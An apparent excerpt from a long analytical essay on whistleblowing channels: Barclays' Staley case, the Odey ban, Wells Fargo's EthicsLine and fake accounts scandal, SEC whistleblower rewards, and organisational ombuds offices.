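Staley thought former colleagues from his previous employer had written the letters to damage the executive and make it harder for Barclays to recruit from competitors. On 28 June he asked Group Security, which investigates threats to the bank, to obtain the shareholder letter and identify its author. He did not pursue the New York letter, because its authors claimed to be employees and the policy might protect them.

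The next day, the heads of compliance, legal and personnel met Staley and his chief of staff. Staley was told that Compliance might treat the letters as whistleblowing reports and that he should not get involved or try to identify the authors. He was frustrated but accepted the advice. The whistleblowing team told Group Security that tracing an anonymous author was unacceptable, and the search stopped.

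The search resumed after a phone call on 8 July. Compliance told Staley that the allegations about recruitment appeared to be unsubstantiated, although its investigation had not finished, and that it would not try to identify an author in these circumstances. According to the FCA, Staley wrongly took this to mean that the shareholder letter no longer counted as a whistleblowing report and that he could decide what to do about it. On 11 July he told Group Security that he had clearance to look for the author. He did not tell the board, Compliance, or the legal and personnel departments.

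Group Security sent the envelope to a Barclays employee in the United States, who asked contacts there for help. By 27 July they had found out when and where someone had bought the postage, and for how much. Staley received this information the same day. The next day he attended a board meeting whose minutes or papers noted that the whistleblowing policy applied to anonymous correspondence. Security staff tried to get video footage of the purchase, but told him on 3 August that they could not. He asked whether they could send the author a reply, and two days later they told him this was impossible.

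Security staff had traced the letter to a particular purchase, but its author stayed anonymous. Video footage might have let Staley recognise the buyer. He thought the same people had probably written both letters, so the footage might also have exposed whoever wrote the New York letter, whom he had meant to leave alone.

Barclays' board learned of the search in early 2017, about half a year after it ended. The FCA did not explain how the board found out. Barclays investigated and reported the matter to both regulators, and Staley apologised to the board. By then the whistleblowing team had closed its cases on the two letters, having found nothing "untoward".

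### How Staley got past the safeguards

Some of Barclays' safeguards worked. The author reached the board without going through Staley, Compliance took charge of the report, and senior colleagues told Staley to stop. But nobody kept him away from the case. On 5 July the whistleblowing team sent him a monthly report that briefly described the investigation into the letters, and Compliance briefed him when he asked for an update. Such briefings are normal for a chief executive, but these gave the subject of a complaint information about its progress, which he could misunderstand.

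Group Security accepted Staley's claim that he had clearance to search for the anonymous author, although the whistleblowing team had told it less than two weeks earlier that such a search was unacceptable. In practice, Compliance decided when anyone could search for an anonymous author. If Group Security had been required to get written approval directly from Compliance, it would have discovered that Compliance had given none.

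Barclays allowed such a search only if the whistleblowing team found a report both false and malicious. This exception is meant to deter people from misusing the channel. Staley believed the shareholder letter met both conditions, but he also believed that some of its allegations about the executive's past were true. The team later found the allegations unsubstantiated, meaning that it lacked enough evidence to support them, not that it had proved them false. The FCA took no position on their accuracy.

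The FCA concluded that Staley had acted negligently rather than deliberately or recklessly. His claim to have clearance is the hardest fact to reconcile with an honest misunderstanding, because Compliance had told him it would not try to identify the author. But Compliance gave this advice on a call, and Staley made no formal record of it, so it would have been difficult to prove that he had understood the advice and ignored it.

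### The penalties

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2018) imposed a fine almost identical to the FCA's. Each regulator started with 10% of Staley's annual income and cut that by 30% because he settled early. Barclays also took back £500,000 of his bonus, according to WealthBriefing.

| Imposed by | On | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FCA | Staley | £321,200 |
| PRA | Staley | £321,230 |
| Barclays | Staley | £500,000 of his bonus |
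| FCA and PRA | Barclays | Special reporting duties until the end of 2020 |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Barclays | $15 million |

The FCA put Staley's income at about £4.6 million a year, so the two fines equalled about 51 days' income, or about 91 days' with the lost bonus. Another chief executive who thought he had a one-in-ten chance of getting caught would expect such a search to cost him about nine days' income, plus some risk to his reputation and career. That is a weak deterrent if the whistleblower's letter could get him fired.

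The special reporting duties may have been more useful than the fines. Barclays had to tell the regulators each year about whistleblowing cases involving allegations against its senior managers, and about any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. According to the Bank of England, these were the first duties of their kind for a regulated firm. Few organisations compile figures on reports about their leaders, and Barclays' annual reports would have shown the regulators whether staff were making such allegations. But the duties lasted less than three years and applied to only one bank.

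New York's financial regulator, which also supervises Barclays, found that several senior managers had failed to follow or apply the whistleblowing policy, according to Financial Reporter's *Barclays receives $15m fine over whistleblowing conduct*. The regulator also considered the board complacent, WealthBriefing reported. Maria Vullo, the regulator's head, said Staley had created an atmosphere in which employees "might doubt that it was safe" to raise concerns, according to City AM's *Barclays fined $15m by US authorities over whistleblower unmasking scandal*. New York did not fine Staley himself, according to American Banker. Barclays' shareholders bore the cost of the $15 million fine.

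New York later issued guidance on whistleblowing to the firms it regulates. A summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2019) lists ten elements of an effective programme, including procedures for managing conflicts of interest. Barclays had needed such procedures when Staley asked for updates.

### The UK rules

The regulators fined Staley under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016. Regulators approve the people who hold a bank's most senior posts, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities. The bank certifies every year that staff in certain other influential jobs are fit to do them. Conduct rules apply to nearly all staff and include a duty to act with "due skill, care and diligence". Staley's was the first case the two regulators brought under the regime, according to Brearley, in *Barclays boss fined more than £640,000 in whistleblowing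 case*.

The regulators could act under the duty of care even though nobody had suffered retaliation. Staley never identified the author, so the author had no dismissal or demotion to sue over. The regulators also did not have to decide whether the shareholder letter was legally a whistleblower's disclosure or whether its allegations were true. They needed to show only that a careful chief executive would have recognised his conflict of interest and kept his distance. In effect, the FCA treated a general duty of care as requiring recusal, but it left the accused person to apply that requirement to himself.

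Since 7 March 2016, banks have also had to appoint a "whistleblowers' champion", normally a non-executive director, to oversee the integrity, independence and effectiveness of their whistleblowing systems, including how those systems protect people who report. A champion who answers to the chairman is better placed than a compliance officer to challenge a chief executive. But in the FCA's chronology of the Barclays case, the champion appears only in the title of the monthly report the whistleblowing team sent to Staley.

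The rest of the whistleblowing rules took effect on 7 September 2016, a month after Staley's last known exchange with Group Security about the author. They require firms to:

- handle anonymous and confidential reports, and take reasonable steps to prevent retaliation;
- pass concerns to the regulators where appropriate, and give feedback where feasible;
- keep records and train staff;
- report to the board at least once a year on how well the system works.

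These rules cover a concern held by "any person" about a breach of the firm's policies, or about behaviour likely to harm its reputation or finances, as well as more serious wrongdoing. They are far wider than California's SB 53. They also remove Staley's main reason for thinking he could try to identify the author of the shareholder letter, which was that the author did not claim to work for Barclays.

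The timing only partly excuses Staley. He knew the rules were about to expand, and the FCA said this should have made him especially careful. His colleagues had also given him the right advice under the old policy. The new rules might have made that advice firmer, but they do not explicitly ban giving the subject of a report information about the inquiry. An annual board report might not have exposed the search either, because Compliance did not know it had resumed.

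### Reports to the regulator

Staff at financial firms can report to the FCA instead of their employer. The law protects them if they disclose, in the public interest, serious matters such as fraud, safety risks or breaches of the law. The FCA received 1,375 whistleblowing reports in the year to March 2026, up 22% from 1,131 the year before, according to the FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). That is about one for every 25 of the nearly 35,000 businesses whose conduct it regulates.

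The FCA described the increase as a sign of continued trust, but reports may also have risen because staff lost confidence in their employers' own channels. The share of people who gave their contact details when reporting is a better sign of trust. It was 68%, about the same as the year before, though this leaves out people who distrusted the FCA too much to contact it at all.

The FCA also publishes the action it took on the cases it closed, many of which began in earlier periods. *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold* (Chmiel, 2026) gives the figures for April to June 2026.

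| | Year to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases closed | 1,252 | 395 |
| Significant action, such as enforcement | 59 (5%) | 56 (14%) |
| Other action, such as visiting the firm | 464 (37%) | 114 (29%) |
| Informed the FCA's work, no direct action | 662 (53%) | 193 (49%) |
| No sign of harm | 43 (3%) | 14 (4%) |
| Other | 24 (2%) | 18 (5%) |

The FCA took significant action in almost as many cases in those three months as in the whole previous year. But the share of cases leading to any direct action was 43.0%, slightly below the 44.3% of a year earlier. The FCA therefore took stronger action in some cases but didn't act on a larger share of them. One quarter is too short to establish a trend.

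Many people use this channel to report concerns about leaders. The 333 reports the FCA received from April to June contained 886 allegations, of which 153 were about the behaviour, conduct or integrity of leaders and senior managers. At most 46% of reports included such an allegation, since one report can contain several. Some of the accused may run small advisory firms rather than large banks. Another 21 allegations concerned firms' whistleblowing systems, so some people report to the FCA that an internal channel has failed.

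These figures do not measure how often staff report concerns internally. Each firm's annual whistleblowing report goes to its own board, so outsiders cannot compare firms or tell how many people told their employer first and went to the FCA only when nothing happened.

### How firms can game the rules

Firms have to tell the FCA when they discipline staff for breaching the conduct rules, which gives them a reason to classify misconduct as something else. A firm that reports no breaches may be well run, may have missed them, or may have classified them as personal disputes.

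The size of the firm helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose one employee in 500 commits a breach each year that deserves discipline. A firm with 50 staff would have no such breach in about 90% of years, so the FCA could learn little from an empty return. A bank with 2,000 staff would have none in only about 2% of years. If such a bank repeatedly reported no breaches, the FCA would have good reason to inspect its disciplinary files.

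A firm must also tell the FCA promptly if it contests a whistleblower's claim at an employment tribunal and loses because of retaliation or unfair dismissal. It can avoid having to report by settling every strong claim before judgment. A settlement may suit the employee, who gets money without the risk of a hearing, but the regulator may never learn of the retaliation.

UK rules limit what a firm can demand in a settlement agreement. The agreement must state that the worker may still make legally protected disclosures, and it may not include warranties about them, such as a declaration that the worker has made none. This helps someone who reads the agreement carefully or has a lawyer, but a frightened employee may remember only that she promised to keep quiet. A firm can still pay for silence about matters that the law does not protect.

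### Crispin Odey: an owner who removed his judges

Staley was able to mislead his security staff but had no power to dismiss Barclays' board. Crispin Odey had more power at Odey Asset Management, the London hedge fund firm he founded and mostly owned. Its executive committee began disciplinary proceedings against him over persistent inappropriate behaviour towards female employees. Odey threatened committee members with personal lawsuits, told them that "HR law did not matter here" and refused to cooperate with a plan to protect female staff, according to Compliance Monitor's *Odey appeals FCA ban and fine over his response to sexual harrassment*.

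The committee had scheduled a hearing for December 2021, then moved it to January 2022. Odey twice used his powers as majority owner to remove the committee's members and make himself its only member. The second time was on 31 March 2022, and he remained in charge of the committee until he appointed two new members that July, according to the FCA. The hearing took place on 29 November 2022. It found that Odey had twice breached conditions the firm had set for him, but that his conduct could not reasonably be considered harassment, according to Foot Anstey's *Enforcement watch*.

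In February 2023 the FCA narrowed its investigation to how Odey had behaved after receiving a final warning from his firm, so it did not have to prove each woman's allegations, which he denied. As an owner, he probably had the power to remove the committee, but the FCA could still argue that using that power to stop an inquiry into himself showed a lack of integrity. In March 2025 it decided to fine him £1,835,200 and ban him from the industry (FCA, *Decision Notice*, 2025).

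Odey appealed to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court, claiming that the FCA had put "undue pressure" on the executive committee. A former partner at the firm denied that the regulator had directly pressured executives to find against him, according to City AM. Such pressure would matter because a committee afraid of its regulator might punish an innocent owner to protect itself. On 14 September 2026 the tribunal dismissed his appeal in a 229-page judgment (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *Crispin Odey loses appeal to overturn lifetime financial services ban*). It upheld all five of the FCA's allegations, including that he had threatened its staff, but reduced the fine to £1.53 million (Brearley, 2026, *Crispin Odey fails to overturn FCA ban*).

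The judgment came almost four and a half years after Odey removed the committee for the second time. An outside regulator could punish an owner whom nobody inside the firm could overrule, but it could not give the women a prompt or independent hearing. The executives who tried to hold the founder to account lost their seats, as most of OpenAI's directors did in 2023. An employee deciding whether to report such an owner would learn that he might eventually lose his career, but that he could remove the people who received her report within days.

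### Misconduct towards colleagues

Since 1 September 2026, the conduct rules for about 37,000 non-bank firms have explicitly covered bullying, harassment and violence against colleagues when linked to a person's role. Firms may have to disclose serious, substantiated cases in references to other financial employers, which makes it harder for an offender to change jobs without the new employer finding out. Birketts says the rules do not apply retrospectively, so they did not determine the outcome of Odey's case.

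They would still depend on a firm like Odey's to investigate honestly. His firm concluded that his conduct was not harassment, and a firm that concludes this has nothing serious to put in a reference. An owner who appoints the people judging him could therefore delay the process or use it to clear his name. The FCA can investigate for itself, but someone has to tell it that the firm's finding is unreliable.

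### Whether regulators punish enough leaders

Critics think that leaders face too little risk of punishment. The regulators warned Staley of a possible fine but did not find that he lacked integrity or was unfit for his job, and he remained chief executive. Moore (2018), in *Barclays*, asked whether staff would feel confident about reporting after the regulators' decision. Priya Dave, a former FCA lawyer, made a similar argument about ordinary reports. According to MoneyAge's *FCA receives 281 whistleblowing reports in Q4 2025*, she was not surprised that fewer people had contacted the FCA in late 2025, given that only 3% of reports led to significant action.

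The FCA can reply that many reports help it even when it takes no direct action, since a vague report may make sense only after others arrive. It has also banned Staley from senior posts, because he approved a letter that gave it an inaccurate account of his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Upper Tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. Therese Chambers, the FCA's joint head of enforcement, said the ruling showed that the FCA "can and will act", as MoneyAge reported in *FCA ban on former Barclays CEO upheld by Tribunal*.

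That reply is better evidence of the FCA's power to protect whistleblowers than of how often it uses that power. The FCA banned Staley for misleading a regulator, whereas his search for a whistleblower cost him about three months' income. The FCA could answer its critics more fully by publishing how many allegations about senior managers led to action. Chmiel notes that the FCA does not connect types of allegation with outcomes, and that confidentiality law limits what it can disclose about particular cases. It should be able to publish national totals for a whole year without identifying anyone.

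## Wells Fargo's ethics line and the US reward programme

For more than a decade, staff at the US bank Wells Fargo used its internal hotline, the EthicsLine, to report that colleagues were cheating to meet sales targets, often by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Many staff thought nobody could meet the targets honestly. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the bank's retail division from 2007 to 2016, was ultimately responsible for the targets, so a complaint about them was also a complaint about her. The bank dismissed thousands of junior employees but kept the targets until 2016.

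The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, later took action against Tolstedt and several colleagues. In one decision, the OCC (2025) cited consultants who had identified about 1.9 million unauthorised accounts from 2013 to 2016. In September 2016 the bank reached a $185 million settlement with regulators, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017).

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) is the fullest account of what went wrong inside the bank. Four independent directors oversaw the investigation, and their law firm conducted 100 interviews. The directors were partly judging their own board, so their account of what its members knew needs checking against the regulator's.

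### Who read the reports

Staff could report to the EthicsLine anonymously or by name. Some reports about sales went to Corporate Investigations, a unit outside the retail division. Others went to the division's own Sales Quality team. Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's risk officer, had overseen that team since 2012. She reported to Tolstedt, so a complaint about sales pressure could go to a team two levels below the person responsible for the sales targets.

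*Recommended Decision* (McNeil, 2022), written by the administrative judge in the OCC's case, describes an anonymous report from Florida in October 2013. A district manager allegedly required each banker to get ten credit cards approved a week, about seven times the official target of 18 a quarter. The employee who made the report was afraid of being identified because she or he was the only person who had been singled out for missing the goals.

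A colleague forwarded the report to the chief auditor, David Julian, and noted that it "will not be logged for Board reporting" because it seemed to concern the sales environment. She had found five other reports about sales from the same town in the previous few weeks, of which three had gone to Sales Quality and two to Corporate Investigations. Julian later called this and five similar allegations "isolated incidences".

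Staff who wrote directly to senior leaders had similar trouble. In May 2013 a New Jersey branch manager, using the name "Mule", emailed Tolstedt and the chief executive, John Stumpf. He wrote that his superiors were coercing staff into opening accounts and that he had already reported this to the ethics line. Tolstedt sent the email to Russ Anderson, who passed it to Corporate Investigations and Sales Quality.

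Sales Quality found possible problems with customer consent at 6 of the district's 11 branches and decided to examine about 20 employees further, although the complaint had been about their leaders. McNeil found no record that Russ Anderson took any further steps to find the root cause.

### How a pattern became a list of individuals

The OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* (2020) quotes a 2012 letter to Tolstedt and the general counsel. The writer did not want their own branch investigated and blamed upper management for raising goals to the "must cheat to achieve" level.

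Corporate Investigations had reached a similar conclusion in 2004. It found that staff cheated because they feared losing their jobs, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or eliminating sales goals. The report went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and others, but the independent directors found no evidence that anyone passed it further up the hierarchy.

The investigators seem to have been independent, and the directors found no sign that any of them felt pressure to drop cases. But they normally investigated whether an individual employee had broken a rule. When they confirmed a breach, the bank usually dismissed the employee without asking what had caused it. Internal auditors then treated the dismissals as evidence that the controls worked. In December 2013 they rated the detection of sales violations "Effective", without interviewing bankers about the causes.

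If 3,000 branches each receive one complaint about a false account, a manager who sees only one complaint will probably blame a dishonest employee, but someone who sees all 3,000 has reason to suspect the sales targets. Several Wells Fargo executives had the totals but often still blamed individual employees. When Stumpf learned in late 2013 that the division was dismissing about 1% of its staff each year for sales violations, he concluded that the other 99% were behaving properly.

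Julian also pointed out that investigators had confirmed only a minority of EthicsLine complaints, about 15–20% as he recalled. But an unconfirmed complaint may still be true. In November 2015 a bank officer told directors that investigators were confirming fraud or policy violations in 75% of sales cases. The two rates cover different groups, since not every complaint led to a full investigation, but the 75% rate gave executives good reason to take the complaints seriously.

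According to American Banker, Michael Bacon, the bank's chief security officer, presented the figures to a committee on staff misconduct in August 2013 and warned that they were "the tip of the iceberg". By Bacon's account, the members agreed that someone should talk to Tolstedt, and the chief administrative officer volunteered. Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer, testified that he did not recall attending. Bacon left in 2014, and the committee stopped meeting.

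His committee included the heads of risk, audit, personnel and legal affairs, but it left the matter to a conversation with Tolstedt, the executive concerned. She had a strong reputation and Stumpf's support, and she controlled who could speak to outsiders. When she learned that a regional leader had discussed sales pressure with Loughlin, she told the leader to stop.

### What reached the board

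According to the OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), the board had received regular reports since 2005 showing that sales violations were the largest category of internal EthicsLine cases.

The independent directors gave a different account of the audit committee's quarterly papers. The papers mentioned sales cases, but in a section of 50 to 150 pages that also covered matters such as embezzlement and falsified expenses. Management did not call sales practices a noteworthy risk until 2014, and the executive summaries had mentioned them only twice since 2005.

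These accounts are compatible, and neither fully excuses the board. Management had buried the figures, but a director who saw the same category at the top for several years could have asked why. In their report, the directors admitted that they had centralised risk management too late, accepted vague plans and not pressed Stumpf hard enough to replace Tolstedt. They did not list their response to the EthicsLine figures as a failing.

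After Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015, the board's risk committee asked how many staff the division had dismissed. A draft paper put the figure at about 1% in each of the previous two years, but someone removed it during a phone call between the division and the bank's lawyers. The directors concluded that Russ Anderson, backed by Tolstedt, had most likely argued that the figure was unreliable, although the head of investigations had defended it.

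The committee instead heard that 230 people had lost their jobs because of one investigation. Investigators had counted 2,522 dismissals and resignations over sales violations in 2013 and 2014, about 11 times as many. Several directors felt misled. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed for their report, on her lawyer's advice.

Bank examiners received a similarly low figure in May 2015, when Russ Anderson told them about 190 dismissals, although the OCC found that she knew of at least 1,000 a year. In January 2010, examiners had asked Tolstedt, who was responsible for the targets, to explain 700 whistleblower complaints about them. She replied that the bank's culture encouraged people to raise valid concerns. The OCC found no evidence that the examiners then demanded an analysis of what caused the complaints.

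Tolstedt eventually accepted a ban from banking and a $17 million penalty (OCC, 2023). She had also forfeited share awards and options worth about $66 million. The OCC banned Russ Anderson and fined her $10 million, part of $18.5 million in combined penalties for her and two audit executives, according to RegReport's *3 former Wells execs fined a combined $18.5M in penalties* (2025). The day after the OCC (2025) decision on Russ Anderson, a petition for review reached a federal appeals court.

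The bank has since moved its ethics, investigations and complaints staff into one office that reports to the board at least twice a year. Personnel and risk staff in the divisions now answer to central departments. These changes should make it harder for a division head to control complaints about herself. They do less to stop a chief executive from doing so, because a chief executive also has authority over the central departments.

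### What happened to people who reported

CNNMoney (2016) interviewed former Wells Fargo employees who said the bank had dismissed them after they called the EthicsLine. One of them, Bill Bado, had also emailed the personnel department in September 2013 about sales practices. The bank dismissed him eight days later for "excessive tardiness". It declined to discuss his case and said it did not tolerate retaliation.

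The US Department of Labor formally examined some cases. Its Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces several whistleblower laws, including some unrelated to workplace safety. OSHA (2017) found that Wells Fargo had dismissed a branch manager in Pomona, California, in September 2011 because she raised concerns that bankers were opening accounts without customers' knowledge. Almost six years after her dismissal, OSHA ordered the bank to reinstate her and pay $577,500.

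The largest orders involved other parts of the bank. The Department of Labor's *OSHA orders Wells Fargo to reinstate whistleblower, fully restore lost earnings* describes a Los Angeles manager who lost his job after reporting suspected fraud to his superiors and the ethics hotline. OSHA awarded him $5.4 million, but both OSHA and the bank said his case was separate from the false accounts, according to Consumerist's *Wells Fargo Ordered To Rehire Whistleblower, Pay $5.4M In Lost Wages* (2017). OSHA took six years to decide the case, in which time he could not find work in financial services, according to Financial Planning's *'Keep quiet'*.

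In 2022 OSHA ordered Wells Fargo to pay more than $22 million to a senior manager in commercial banking near Chicago, ThinkAdvisor (2022) reported. The manager had repeatedly told area managers and the ethics line about conduct that seemed to break financial laws.

These orders show that employees could suffer for calling the hotline, but not how often they did. The independent directors' law firm looked for a pattern of retaliation over sales complaints and had not found one by April 2017, when its review was still unfinished. It examined ten files from a list of 115 possible whistleblower cases and found no documents suggesting deliberate retaliation. It also approached 11 former employees, and three agreed to talk.

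The bank's employment lawyers checked 885 more files, mostly those of people who had given their names to the EthicsLine and faced discipline within a year. They found "concerns" in eight, or under 1%, but they were looking for suspicious individual files and do not appear to have compared callers with similar employees who had not called. The review of callers also missed people who had called anonymously but whose managers guessed who they were.

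Tim Sloan, who succeeded Stumpf, told staff that Wells Fargo had found "some instances" in which it had not handled reports appropriately, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Wells Fargo Admits to Issues With Its Ethics Line*.

Dismissal could also hurt an employee's chances of finding another job. US financial firms file a form called a U5 when certain staff leave, and future employers can read it. Former Wells Fargo workers told NPR (2016) that the bank had written inaccurate, damaging comments on their U5s after they resisted sales pressure. If they were right, L, the loss from retaliation, included work at other firms as well as their job at the bank.

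### What hotline statistics can show

Many Wells Fargo staff used the bank's hotline, EthicsLine, and they kept using it even though it was not changing the sales targets. The OCC alleged that EthicsLine complaints rose every year from 2006 to 2014, and that nearly half of the EthicsLine cases Corporate Investigations took on each year involved sales.

This complicates a well-known finding about hotlines. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analysed more than a million internal reports from US public companies and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, a fairly large difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

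The data came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and so benefits if heavy use looks healthy. The study cannot show that the reports prevented lawsuits, since well-run companies may both encourage reporting and break fewer laws. Even if the link is causal, it is an average and may not hold at every company. Tolstedt gave examiners much the same explanation for heavy reporting in 2010, and it was wrong for her division.

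For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 firms about possible misconduct and found that about a fifth had obstacles to reporting. Because he knew what he had tried to report, he did not have to rely on the firms' own records. A board could commission similar tests of its own hotline to learn whether reports get through, but a harmless test could not show how the company would treat a true allegation against its chief executive.

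Wells Fargo's board needed to know how many reports blamed a manager or a sales target, how many of those went to that manager's own staff, and whether they led to any change other than firing the employee who opened the account.

### Rewards for reporting to the SEC

US employees can take some concerns to the SEC, the financial markets regulator, and may receive money for doing so. Congress created this reward programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person qualifies by voluntarily giving original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. The award is between 10% and 30% of the money collected.

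The table covers the last two fiscal years, which end in September. The figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and from two law firms, Phillips & Cohen and Outten & Golden, which have a commercial interest in whistleblowing cases.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tips | 24,980 | About 27,000 |
| Total awards | Over $255 million | Over $60 million |
| People who received awards | 47 | 48 |
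| Average award | $5.4 million | $1.3 million |
| Awards reduced for unreasonable delay | 3 | 8 |

The number of tips is a poor measure of how many people use the programme. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips in 2024, and everyone else sent fewer than 11,000. Mass filing takes the sender little effort, but it takes up staff time and makes the trend hard to interpret. The average award is also misleading, because two people shared about $98 million in 2024. In 2025 there was about one recipient for every 560 tips, although the SEC often pays awards years after the tip.

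In the decision rule, an award raises V, the value of a successful report. The engineer with unvested shares would report her chief executive only if V exceeded $9.1 million. Putting the matter right was worth $400,000 to her, so an award would have to supply the other $8.7 million. The sanctions would need to reach $29 million at the maximum award rate of 30%, or $87 million at 10%.

The SEC also accepts anonymous tips from people who have a lawyer. If anonymity halved her chance of punishment to 25%, sanctions of $14 million would be enough at the 30% award rate. But she could receive an award only if the chief executive had broken securities law, for instance by misleading investors about the failed test. Hiding a dangerous result from colleagues might not qualify.

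### Reporting internally first

Companies worried that rewards would lead staff to bypass internal channels, so the SEC wrote rules to encourage internal reporting. If someone reports to their company and then to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC uses the date of the internal report, so they do not lose their place to a later whistleblower. If the company investigates and passes its findings to the SEC, the employee can get credit for those too. The SEC may also pay a larger award to someone who used the company's internal system.

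The rules are stricter for directors, officers and compliance or audit staff, who usually cannot claim an award for information that reached them through the company's own reporting procedures. One exception lets them claim an award if they go to the SEC at least 120 days after telling the audit committee or certain senior officials. The restriction stops a compliance officer from immediately claiming an award for a colleague's report, and the exception gives the company a deadline to deal with the problem.

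The law on retaliation creates the opposite incentive. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers, but not the SEC, about suspected securities violations, and the company dismissed him. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

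People who report only internally at public companies can still use the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which OSHA made the $22 million order against Wells Fargo, but they normally have to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. Dodd-Frank lets people who have reported to the SEC go straight to federal court, gives them years to do so and doubles their back pay. An employee who reports internally and plans to contact the SEC later could therefore lose the stronger protection if the company dismisses her first. She can avoid this by reporting to the company and the SEC on the same day, but the company then has no time to solve the problem on its own.

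### Whether an outside route weakens internal channels

Rewards could plausibly harm internal reporting. An employee who might receive millions from a regulator has less reason to tell a manager, who could fix the problem before it leads to a fine. Because the award is a share of the sanctions, she may also gain by waiting. A 20% award on a $2 million penalty is $400,000, but if the misconduct continues until the penalty is $20 million, the award is $4 million. The SEC can reduce awards for late reports to discourage this.

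Evidence from health care suggests that money affects who exposes fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds revealed by outsiders or staff, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where employees can often claim rewards under the False Claims Act, they exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries.

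This comparison supports rewards as a way to expose fraud, but health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. It also does not show whether the employees bypassed their managers or reported externally after their managers ignored them. If most had already reported internally, the rewards added external reports without replacing internal ones.

According to AIWI's figures, most whistleblowers in successful SEC cases had reported internally first, which supports that explanation. But the SEC's rules encourage internal reporting, so the figures cannot show how many people would have reported internally without the programme. A stronger test would compare hotline reports before and after a reward became available, both at companies the reward covered and at similar companies it did not cover.

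An outside route can also strengthen an internal one, because ignoring an employee is riskier for executives who know she can go to a regulator in 120 days. This could raise q, the chance in the decision rule that an internal report succeeds, even for people who never contact the regulator.

Wells Fargo's history is consistent with this. Internal complaints had risen for years with little effect on the sales goals. After the Los Angeles Times published articles in 2013, based partly on interviews with current and former staff, the division lowered its 2014 goals, though they were still too high for staff to achieve. In September 2016, days after settling with regulators, the bank announced that it would end the goals.

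Outside pressure also led to some evasion. According to the OCC's charges, the division responded to the articles by pausing its search for suspicious accounts for about seven months to limit dismissals. When it resumed the search, about 30,000 employees a month showed signs of moving customers' money to make new accounts look genuine, and the division referred an average of three a month for investigation. People who went directly to the regulator did not always get a proper response either. Between March 2012 and September 2016, the OCC's complaints unit sent its bank supervisors 14 whistleblower cases about Wells Fargo's sales practices, and the supervisors' filing system held no documents for eight of them.

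## Ombuds offices: confidential help outside the chain of command

In an ombuds office, an employee can talk through a concern before deciding whether anyone else should hear it. People who report to a hotline or a regulator usually lose control of what happens next. The ombuds, or ombudsman, who runs the office works for the organisation but has no part in managing it. *The Unique—and Effective—Quartet of Standards of Practice of Organizational Ombuds* (Rowe and MacAllister, 2025) cites an estimate that organisations were appointing at least one new ombuds a week.

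Much of the theory and evidence comes from Mary Rowe. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) appointed her in 1973 as an early ombuds of this kind, and she held the post for almost 42 years.

### The four standards

The field's professional body overhauled its standards of practice in 2022, according to the International Ombuds Association's *Clarifications to the IOA SOPs and Code of Ethics* (2026). There are four:

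- Independence: the ombuds reports to the highest possible authority and holds no other job that could compromise the role.
- Impartiality: the ombuds argues for a fair process but takes nobody's side.
- Confidentiality: the ombuds keeps visitors' names and conversations secret. The main exceptions are when a visitor agrees to disclosure, when the law requires it, and when there seems to be an imminent risk of serious harm.
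- Informality: the ombuds cannot formally investigate, overrule a manager or discipline anyone, and nobody has to use the office.

Rowe and MacAllister argue that each standard depends on the other three. An ombuds who made management decisions would have to keep records of them, and managers or courts could then demand those records. An ombuds who worked for the compliance department would find it hard to withhold a name from it. They warn that an ombuds office will probably fail if its organisation adopts only some of the standards. The association's final draft of new standards, released in June 2026, would stop organisations from claiming to follow the standards while leaving some out, according to Ombuds Blog's *IOA Seeks Feedback on Final Draft of Standards of Practice* (2026).

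### Rowe's case for an office without barriers

Rowe thinks most organisations need a "zero-barrier" office, one that people find safe, accessible, fair and credible. "In real life many people are afraid to act much of the time," she said in an interview that Ombuds Blog (2016) quoted. She told MIT Sloan that the retaliation people fear most is losing a relationship, for example when a manager or coworker turns cold. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees also mentioned damaged relationships slightly more often than lost jobs or promotions.

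Someone with that fear may avoid any channel that could start an inquiry without their consent. With rare exceptions, a visitor to an ombuds decides whether anyone else learns of the conversation. In the decision rule's terms, a visit takes little effort (c) and carries a low chance of punishment (r), so it can be worthwhile even if the visitor gains only information. An ombuds who has seen how the organisation treated similar complaints can correct visitors who misjudge their chances.

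The argument holds only if people believe the promise of confidentiality. One employee in Detert and Treviño's study evidently doubted it, and asked who paid the ombudsman's salary.

An ombuds can act on a concern without exposing anyone. *Consider Generic Options When Complainants and Bystanders Are Fearful* (Rowe, 2023) describes one of Rowe's first cases, in which a laboratory secretary was working more than three hours of unpaid overtime a week. This was illegal, but the secretary liked her boss and wanted nothing done about it. With her permission, Rowe mentioned unpaid overtime at a meeting of the whole department, along with several other common concerns. The department head took the matter to the personnel office. The university began to monitor working hours better, and Rowe heard that many secretaries received back pay.

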